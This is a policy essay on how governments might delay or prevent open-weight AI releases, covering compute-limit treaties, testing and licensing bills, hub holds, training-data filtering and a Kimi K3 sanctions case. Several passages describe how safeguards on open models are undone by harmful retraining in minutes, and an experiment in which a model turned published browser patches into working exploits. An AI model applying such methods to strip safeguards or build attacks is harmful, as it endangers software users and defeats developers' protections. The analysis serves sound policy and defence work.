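In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time before a dangerous ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and argues that governments should use it mainly to prepare. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government trying to keep everyone from getting a dangerous ability would therefore have to watch more people each year, with less and less success. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

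The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that controlling nuclear weapons took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was possible at all only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued that restricting AI becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They proposed reducing the harm an AI ability does once it has spread.

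For cybersecurity, Toner suggests helping operators of power grids and other critical systems rework their security, and getting the best closed models into defensive software before attackers have anything as good. For biology, Toner's suggestions include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and building vaccine factories that can expand quickly. AISI similarly describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

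One objection is that many defenders are too slow. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot, and that the industry shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more, a claim Papadatos thought was overstated.

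An experiment by Epoch AI gives some support to Papadatos. Browser makers often publish the code that fixes a flaw before the update reaches users. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for Firefox. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model used them to work out what the flaws were and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. This was a controlled test, and Firefox's makers could respond by shipping updates sooner.

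Toner concedes much of this. Toner doubts that adaptation will be enough if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, and doesn't offer adaptation as an answer to the danger of humans losing control of AI systems. Toner also gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to hold back widely available versions of a dangerous ability for a limited time. The other is to forecast the ability earlier, for example by testing how much a closed model helps novices with biological tasks.

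The disagreement is therefore largely about how long a restriction has to last. Stopping a release and preparing for it don't compete for the same people, since the first needs trade lawyers and the second needs computer technicians. Suppose a hospital system needs two years to replace its vulnerable machines, and an open model that can attack them will arrive in six months. The hospitals would be exposed for a year and a half. Delaying the release by a year would reduce that to six months, provided the hospitals kept replacing machines during the extra year.

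## Where training or release can be stopped before publication

An enforcer can try to delay or prevent an open weight release at several points between planning the training run and uploading the weights. If it acts early, it has time to correct mistakes but doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do. Waiting until it can test the model leaves less time to use the results.

| Point | Trigger | Who decides | Time it can buy | How failure shows |
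|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | A planned run above a computing threshold | States under a treaty, or a regulator | Years | Undeclared chips, or a surprisingly capable model |
| Notice of training | A planned run above a computing threshold | The developer reports to a regulator | None by itself | A large model that nobody reported |
| Testing | A finished model | Government testers | Days or weeks | Publication before the results |
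| Approval | An application to release | A licensing office | As long as the office refuses | Publication without a licence |
| Order against one release | Evidence about that model | Usually the home government | Until the government lifts it | The upload |
| Hold by a hub | An attempted upload | The hub | Hours, if the developer is determined | A torrent, or a page on another hub |
| Hosted access first | The developer's launch | Usually the developer | About two weeks in recent cases | A leak, or publication despite bad results |

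### Limits on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with notes on each article. It would stop anyone from training the most dangerous models. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Open weights are a side issue in the draft, but preventing these models from being trained would also prevent their release.

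The draft bases its rules on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23, on a model that has already finished pretraining | Banned |

These limits are low. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took almost six times as many operations as the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit operations, which inspectors can count. For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and training data. Officials could ask for copies of the model during the run and order a pause if its abilities worried them.

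*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, treated 30 days of silence from the agency as approval unless the agency asked for more time, so an overworked agency might have let a dangerous project through. Under the later draft, training can't start until both inspectors have signed, so an overworked agency would delay harmless projects instead.

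The draft also controls chips, because otherwise people could train models in secret. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility under inspection. Anyone at or below that limit could keep their chips at home. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would need about 29 years to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5.

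Large clusters are the most urgent to control and the easiest to find. Assuming faster chips, Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in 12 days, and 100 H100s in about four months. They would have authorities register clusters of 1,000 by the tenth day and clusters of 100 by the hundredth. Satellites can pick out a site with 10,000 chips by its size and heat. To find a cluster of 100, authorities would rely more on sting operations and monitoring the black market. Sales records would help, but they have gaps. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

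If one state suspected another of cheating, it could ask for an inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the coalition's Executive Council would first have to agree unanimously. Its initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having each country's intelligence services check compliance independently.

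Better training methods would also weaken the limits. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, then in a little over four years a developer could use 10^22 operations to match a model that takes 10^24 today, and wouldn't have to tell anyone. The draft therefore bans research that would make training much more efficient, and lets officials lower the thresholds at short notice. If the research ban failed, the first sign might be an unusually capable model from a small laboratory.

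The draft forbids states to help anyone publish banned research, but none of its fifteen articles specifically covers publishing weights, so a developer that had trained a model lawfully could apparently still release it. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models that are already public. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 operations. The cap of 10^23 operations on further training is meant to prevent large improvements to these models, such as the one Z.ai made when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. The cap wouldn't prevent anyone from removing a model's safeguards, which takes far less computing.

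A state accused of a violation would have five days to respond, according to MIRI's *Summary*. The Executive Council could then demand closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. The draft allows states, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of a superintelligence project. An attacking state would have to explain publicly what it had attacked and why, and end its attacks once the project had stopped. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. That promise would be hard to enforce against a nuclear-armed state whose data centres had been attacked.

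Even a working treaty might give little warning if a state openly broke it. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets people keep running existing models, so the chips would still be there. They estimate that 10,000 H100s could pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in just over a day, though a much larger model would take months. If states destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a state that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the services that run on the chips. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips, and they acknowledge that governments aren't yet willing to sign such a treaty.

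### Notice of training and tests of the finished model

When developers must report a training run, the enforcer learns which developer to watch, although the report doesn't stop the run. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it.

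Whether the two-week reporting deadline is soon enough depends on when the two weeks begin. A run of 10^25 operations takes 29 days on 10,000 H100s, each performing 400 trillion operations a second. A developer that reports within two weeks of planning the run gives the Commission a month or more before the model is finished. A developer that says it didn't expect to cross the threshold could report two weeks after training ends, when it might already have published the weights. Kimi K2.5 would have fallen below the threshold. The Commission can also designate smaller models as risky, but only if it knows about them.

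Some American proposals would give even less notice. A draft federal law from June 2026 would let a developer publish its report on a new model at the same time as the model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, had a similar rule. It would also have made large developers register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly independent audit, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The government would at least know from the register which developers to watch, but not what they were about to publish.

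The government can learn more from testing if it gets access in time. Roll Call reported that in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the government can request access under the order up to 30 days before release, and that the order states it doesn't create a licensing requirement. Thirty days would be much longer than the three working days AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6. But a developer can offer fewer days or none, and the framework apparently doesn't yet cover open models.

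The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have required developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Compulsory testing has to come with a power to act on the results, because otherwise a developer could submit a model, receive a bad report and publish the model anyway.

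Open-weight models also need different tests from hosted ones. Testers of a hosted model mostly check how it behaves with its safeguards on. Once the weights are public, the worst user will retrain the model, so testers have to do the same. They might train it on harmful examples or edit the weights directly, then measure what it can do. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* explains that ordinary question-and-answer testing gives only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. It recommends a lower threshold for acting on dangerous abilities in open models than in hosted ones.

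Developers rarely report such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining it for harmful purposes before release. A government usually can't run these tests properly through the developer's servers, because it needs the weights. A developer might hesitate to give them to a foreign government, but it has little reason to keep them secret if it plans to publish them two weeks later.

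### Approval before release

Under an approval rule, the developer has to wait for the government to say yes. Three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would give the government some power of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

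Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest in restricting releases. It would create a full licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, although the June order is worded as voluntary.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model, even inside the company that made it, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. That version would also have overridden new state laws in some areas. The revised bill, like the other two, leaves stronger state laws in place.

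The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators might see a dangerous ability while a company was still developing the model, which could give the government months more warning than a test just before launch. But most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to eight months, so they would probably match today's best closed models well before then.

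Each bill's power to stop an open weight release depends on how it defines a release. If a law covered only commercial services, a developer that couldn't get approval to host a model might still be free to upload the weights. Uploads need approval more than hosting does, because the government can have a hosted model switched off later but can't recall uploaded weights. A law that covered uploads would face free speech objections in American courts.

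The regulator also needs enough staff. Suppose an office can review ten models a year and receives 25 applications. The other 15 models are released unexamined if silence counts as approval, or held back if it counts as refusal, even though most of them are probably harmless. A high threshold for review would shorten the queue, but it would miss small models that specialise in a dangerous area, such as biology.

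A developer can also ignore the law. An American licensing office could ask a court to stop an American company, but it would have little power over a company uploading weights from Beijing. The office might still deter American hosts from offering the unlicensed model.

### Orders and holds against a single model

A government may not need to license every model if it can stop the few that worry it. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The companies would also have to build the technical means to shut down, throttle or suspend their powerful systems.

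No developer can shut down copies of published weights. If Congress passed the bill and the duty applied to open models, a company might have to choose between complying and publishing. The bill, though about emergencies, could work as a permanent ban on releasing the most powerful models openly, perhaps without its sponsors intending it.

A government can restrict a single model quickly. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after they launched. Chinese developers have recently waited 11 to 14 days after a hosted launch to release the weights. A government that already had the legal power could act in that time against a company on its own territory, but it couldn't if the developer uploaded the weights without warning.

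An order to stop a release also has to reach everyone who already has the weights. Some of the providers that offered Kimi K3 on its first day may have had them in advance. If a government had ordered Moonshot the day before to stop the release, it would have needed to know who those providers were and whether they would obey. One of them, or a disgruntled employee, could have put the weights on BitTorrent.

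The last point of control is the hub that hosts the weights. Hugging Face, for example, could hold a new model for review, under its own rules or on a government's orders. It might struggle to tell which models to hold, since Casper and colleagues note that hubs have trouble identifying models that break their existing rules. Holding the official page of a famous model would be easier, but it would delay the release only if the developer was willing to wait rather than publish the weights elsewhere.

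A hub can also restrict who downloads a model. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program* is a demonstration page that recreates Z.ai's application form for security partners. Applicants must log in, and someone reviews each request by hand before granting access. This suits a developer that wants to share weights with a few trusted organisations.

Limiting weights to approved recipients becomes less effective as the number of recipients grows. Suppose each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 100 recipients and 63% with 1,000. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA leaked even though Meta had limited access in this way. If weights would be dangerous no matter who had them, it is safer to let people use the model without giving them the file.

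### Hosted access before the weights

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Axios reported that the company had trained the model specifically to find security flaws, by letting it practise in controlled environments, and that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5. Z.ai first let selected security partners use the model in controlled settings. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai helped to write, the company then offered wider hosted access, and it published the weights only after its safety evaluations.

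During such a period, defenders can use the model while attackers still lack its weights. Axios reported that Z.ai claimed its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, but the flaws found must still be fixed. If maintainers had learned of 1,000 serious flaws on launch day, they would have had to fix more than 70 a day to finish within the two weeks.

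*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to stay registered while they use the models that are best at hacking. Z.ai's restrictions ended when it uploaded the weights.

A hosted period can also prevent harm by revealing a reason not to publish, but only if the developer is willing to cancel. The framework recommends full release for models in its green zone, staged or restricted release for those in the yellow zone, and no release for those in the red zone until the developer has evaluated them again. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai announced how long the delay would last, then ran the process and made the decision itself. An enforcer that wanted more than a short delay could require the developer to pass an independent test before setting a release date.

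Developers can also hide their identity by offering a model anonymously through hosted services before releasing its weights. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 Flash, a version with 320 billion weights, under the name Ox Alpha. The model quickly became popular on OpenRouter and other services, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Z.ai then confirmed that the model was its own and released the weights. An enforcer could have tested Ox Alpha's capabilities, but might not have known which company to contact or whether that company planned to release the weights.

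Researchers have looked for ways to share a model's weights without giving up control. One is to let users run some of the model's layers while the developer keeps the rest on a server. This slows the model down, and Casper and colleagues note that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, at least in small models. Another is to encrypt the published weights so that people can run the model only with the developer's help. Current methods are practical for models with tens of millions of weights, but Kimi K3 is tens of thousands of times larger.

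### Why the developer's home state has the most power

Before publication, the government of the country where a developer works can search the developer's offices, order its cloud provider to cut it off and arrest its directors, all without another country's permission. A foreign government usually has to use its control over something the developer wants from abroad, such as customers or chips, as the United States did with its November 2026 rule on rented computing.

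Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means. The release of leading Chinese open models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 therefore suggests that officials didn't consider the risk unacceptable.

China has reasons to like open models, which put Chinese technology into products around the world and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. Publishing weights also helps start-ups that are short of chips, because others then supply the machines to run the model. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness". But Webster points out that Xi used the same speech to call for keeping AI secure and controllable, and thinks Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

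Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead China to crack down on open models, since the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach a large audience. A cyber threat to China's interests seems more likely to cause a crackdown. If so, foreign governments may do better by showing Beijing how an open model endangers Chinese banks and power stations than by threatening the company that made it. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States work with China on shared standards for open models that could help people make biological weapons, which neither government wants terrorists to have.

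In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls could apply to some releases. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would simplify licensing for open-source exports and exempt technology that is already public.

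The exemption resembles the American one for published software. In both countries, a developer's first upload can take a model outside export law. The simpler licences could still let Chinese officials examine a model before that upload, if those officials treat publication as an export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The draft is not a ban on open models. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and gave preventing misuse as one of its aims.

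A home state's power to stop a release doesn't help other countries if that state wants the release to happen. It might see the model as a commercial success or as an answer to American chip controls, or its own laboratories might be releasing the model.

### Making the released file less dangerous

If an enforcer can't stop a release, or doesn't want to, it can try to reduce the dangerous knowledge in the weights. The most promising method is to remove harmful material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Before pretraining, for example, a developer might filter out papers about making viruses more dangerous.

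The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that, in an experiment with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering the training data was more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful retraining as defences added after training. The filtering didn't significantly reduce the model's other abilities, and Casper and colleagues report that it took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. For a run the size of Kimi K2.5's, 1% would be about four hours on 10,000 H100s.

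The filter also threw out many harmless documents, because the researchers had given up some accuracy to make it cheap to run. Developers may not find out that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, when fixing the problem means starting again. OpenAI tried a version of filtering on gpt-oss, but it proved ineffective in later tests.

Filtering training data seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science. It works less well for narrow topics, or for general behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Hacking is especially awkward to filter because the same knowledge helps people attack software and protect it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, was still good at hacking after Moonshot cut hacking data from its training.

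Users can also supply what the filter removed. In another test described by Casper and colleagues, a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a text containing the answer. Filtering therefore protects less against a trained biologist than against people who don't know what to search for.

Developers can also train a finished model to resist harmful retraining, for example by simulating attacks during training and rewarding the model for staying safe afterwards. Developers often report that their defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attacked them, the best lasted only several hundred steps of retraining. The UK AI Security Institute found that people could undo current defences in minutes with a few dozen examples. Defences that last longer tend to damage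 the model's general knowledge.

The number of steps may also exaggerate the protection. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker's main difficulty could be finding suitable training examples, and nobody knows how hard that is. A newer approach confines dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the model during pretraining and leaves that part out of the release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that researchers have shown this only on a small scale.

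The developer has to take all these measures before publication, because releasing a safer version later doesn't replace the copies people already have. A regulator that first sees a model two weeks before its release can ask for more safety training, which is quick to add but also easy to remove. If the regulator wants dangerous material filtered out of the training data, it has to tell the developer before pretraining starts or ask the developer to train the model again.

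## Kimi K3: a sanctions threat, a release on schedule and later limits on computing power

On 22 July 2026, five days before Moonshot AI was due to publish the weights of Kimi K3, American officials threatened the company with sanctions. Moonshot published the weights on schedule. But the officials objected to how Moonshot had built the model, not to its publication, which makes the case weaker evidence about whether threats can deter a release.

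### Eleven days in July

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July (17 July in China) and promised to release the weights by 27 July. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026), analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Anthropic's Fable 5 until early 2027. Moonshot had a lot to lose from sanctions. Investors had valued it at more than $20 billion in May, and it was reportedly preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong.

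Moonshot also had a practical reason to publish. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch because it had run out of computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Krywko that publishing the weights would let Moonshot draw on computing capacity that other companies had built. Moonshot could also earn money from some of those companies. Willison quotes a licence term that requires businesses selling access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if their revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months.

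Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the first threat on 21 July, when he said on Fox Business that the United States could sanction foreign companies for stealing from American models and that officials would look into it "in the coming days or weeks", according to MeriTalk. The next day Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable on a large scale. He also alleged that the company had used Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, probably for training, despite American export controls. Moonshot denied that K3 owed its performance to distillation, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Bessent then wrote on X that sanctions and designations on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist, were "on the table". American suppliers need a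 licence to sell to a listed company, and these licences are hard to get.

Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days before K3's launch, because Anthropic had switched it off for much of June. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in K3's training, but it had almost certainly started pretraining earlier. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that even Dean Ball, a senior strategist at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance.

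On 23 July, the British and American testing institutes reported that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. A day later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, led an open letter in defence of open models. Twenty-five organisations signed it at first, and 132 had signed by 28 July, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, according to Caixin Global. Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies separately opposed sanctions.

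Moonshot AI announced the release in advance on a Hugging Face countdown page, *Kimi-K3* (2026), which gave the date and promised the weights "right here on this page". Chang (2026) confirmed in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* that the weights came out on 27 July. The Chinese government rejected the American accusations the same day. In the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), the spokesperson said that the accusations lacked evidence, pointed out that many American companies opposed sanctions, and promised "all measures necessary" to defend China's interests.

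### A threat about distillation, not publication

What mattered to Moonshot was how much publishing the weights would raise the chance of sanctions. The threat would deter it if

(p₁ − p₀) × S > G

where p₁ is the chance of sanctions if it publishes, p₀ is the chance if it doesn't, S is what sanctions would cost it and G is what it gains by publishing.

Suppose, for illustration, that sanctions would cost Moonshot $7 billion, about a third of its value in May, and that publishing K3 was worth $1 billion to the company. If publishing raised the chance of sanctions from 5% to 30%, it would add $1.75 billion to Moonshot's expected loss, and the company should not publish. But Kratsios had accused Moonshot of things it had already done, so it might have faced sanctions even without publishing. If publishing raised the chance only from 25% to 30%, it would add $0.35 billion, and Moonshot should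 publish.

The reported statements included no request that Moonshot keep the weights private. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration was defending open-weight models while calling covert, large-scale distillation theft. Since nobody clearly threatened sanctions for publishing the weights, the release doesn't show that such a threat can't prevent publication.

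Moonshot also had reason to doubt that sanctions would come at all. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) described a Reuters report that, the year before, a committee of several US agencies had approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. The Trump administration had held off because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) connects the delay to President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping.

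A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. If that accusation hadn't led to a listing, a company accused of copying a competitor's product could reasonably hope to avoid one too.

According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), administration officials had also considered other measures in 2025: blacklisting several Chinese AI developers, issuing a security warning about them, making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for breaches, and using supply-chain rules against the models. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all of these plans.

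But Moonshot couldn't be sure that the same thing would happen again. Axios also reported that some opponents of restrictions had left the White House and that support for a ban was growing. On 24 July Uren said the administration "seems certain" to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. Moonshot's directors could have read these reports before the release, but the reports don't show how likely the directors thought sanctions were.

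### What could have stopped the upload

An enforcer that wanted to keep K3's weights private had several options before 27 July.

| Measure | Who could have taken it | Likely effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| Order Moonshot to keep the weights private | Beijing | Would probably have stopped it |
| Offer to drop the sanctions threat in return for a delay | Washington | Might have bought time for testing |
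| Ban American cloud companies from dealing with Moonshot | Washington | Would have made publishing less profitable |
| Order Hugging Face to refuse the files | Washington | A delay of hours, if Moonshot was determined |
| Cut off Moonshot's chips | Washington and the countries where the chips were | Almost none, because K3 was already trained |

Beijing had by far the most direct power over Moonshot. Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reported on 21 July that Beijing was already considering limits on foreign access to leading Chinese models. But Xi had just spoken in favour of open source, and stopping the release after the American threat might have looked like giving in. A private request from Washington, made before any public accusation, would have been easier for Beijing to grant.

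The United States could also have offered Moonshot a deal, such as suspending the sanctions threat if Moonshot gave testers the weights and waited 60 days before publishing them. This would have given Moonshot a reason to delay the release, which the actual threat did not. But American officials would have struggled to argue that K3 was too dangerous to publish, because their own testers had just found it well behind the best closed models at hacking.

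Officials discussed a ban on cloud deals, along with sanctions and a blacklist of companies that make open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times report. If the government had announced a ban on cloud deals before 27 July, Moonshot could have expected less revenue from American hosts. It would still have gained users elsewhere, and it could have published the weights anyway.

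An order to Hugging Face would have been easy to target, because the countdown page showed exactly where and when the files would appear. But Moonshot could have uploaded them to ModelScope in China instead.

Cutting off Moonshot's supply of chips might even have backfired. The company needed a great deal of computing power to train K3 and serve its customers, but almost none to upload the model's weights. With fewer chips, it could not have served as many customers itself and would have had more reason to let other companies run the model.

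Eleven days may have been enough time for the US government to act, judging by its June order to Anthropic. But Moonshot was outside American jurisdiction, and action against it would have hurt American companies. Chinese models account for about 60% of the tokens that American companies use on OpenRouter, according to CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*. The government was also still gathering evidence. TechCentral.ie's *US v China* reported that the export control bureau BIS was formally investigating the use of restricted chips by Moonshot and other Chinese companies.

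The Decoder reports that after the outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Industry officials expected no hard measures before Xi's visit in September. The administration's reasons for not acting were therefore mainly political, and more time between the hosted launch and the weight release might have made little difference.

### What followed for Moonshot

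American attention soon moved from K3 to future models and customers. Two days after K3's release, Senator Tom Cotton (2026) wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking for strict controls on chips, a ban on government contractors' use of Chinese models, and support for American open models. He did not propose trying to remove existing copies of K3. In August the White House completed its voluntary framework for testing AI models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework says it should not be taken to restrict open models after their release.

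In late August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about offering K3 through their cloud services, according to China Money Network. Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue. China Money Network's *China’s Moonshot AI Expands to Singapore with New Sales Role Listed* (2026) reports that the company advertised a sales job in Singapore in October. On 4 November, 100 days after releasing K3's weights, Moonshot released the weights of the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the threat of sanctions was meant to discourage further releases, it had not deterred Moonshot by then.

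The United States appears not to have sanctioned or blacklisted Moonshot by early December. In late November the Commerce Department added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, including Singapore-based Megaspeed but not Moonshot. It cited a significant risk that the seven would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not say that any had done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

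### Limits on computing power

The American rule on rented computing took effect on 19 November and addresses the kind of access that Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using in Thailand. BIS did not present the rule as a response to K3, but said that Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. China threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

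The rule would make it harder, but not necessarily impossible, to train a model like K3 abroad. A company with about 760 H100s, the rule's threshold, would need about seven months to repeat the training of the older Kimi K2.5. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, so a company can't avoid the threshold just by spreading a training run across several sites. The rule also covers chips that a data centre bought for another purpose and later uses for Chinese customers.

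BIS formally ended the Biden-era controls on model weights at the same time, so American export policy now relies more on restricting chips to slow Chinese developers.

Chinese developers may have slowed down, but the signs are hard to interpret. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 had been delayed and that Kimi K4 might come around mid-2027. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026, so a mid-2027 release would fit the same yearly interval. That makes GLM-5.5 the clearer case of a delay.

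The November rule can't explain much of any delay so far. Data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Some may have cut off customers early, especially after BIS began its investigation. But American developers have also been trying to stop competitors from distilling their models, which could slow Chinese developers too. A company with few chips has more reason to distil, because learning from another model's answers can save computing power. If it falls behind, outsiders can't easily tell whether it lacked chips or answers to learn from. Ordinary technical problems could also delay a model.

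If these measures delay the next generation of open models, defenders will have more time to prepare for it, but the delay will not affect the copies of K3 that people already have.

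## When stopping a release early is worth its costs

If the United States had managed to stop the release of Kimi K3, it might have kept a useful model from the public for little gain in safety, since its own testers had found K3 well behind the best closed models at hacking. An enforcer often has to decide with less information. If it delays a release, it can still allow it a few months later, but it can't undo a release it has already allowed.

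Economists analysed this kind of choice in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people could develop now or leave alone for the time being. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. Planners can't quickly replace a forest they have cut down, but if they wait a year, they can still cut it down if the road turns out to be worth it. Using averages ignores what they could learn in the meantime.

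The same reasoning works for a hypothetical open model. Suppose that publishing it is worth $2 billion if it is safe and costs $50 billion if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 2%. Publishing at once is worth, on average,

0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 50 = $0.96 billion

An enforcer that looked only at this average would allow the release. But suppose that two months of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, and that the delay would cost $0.4 billion in lost use. The enforcer would then allow the release only if the model was safe, which gives

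0.98 × 2 − 0.4 = $1.56 billion

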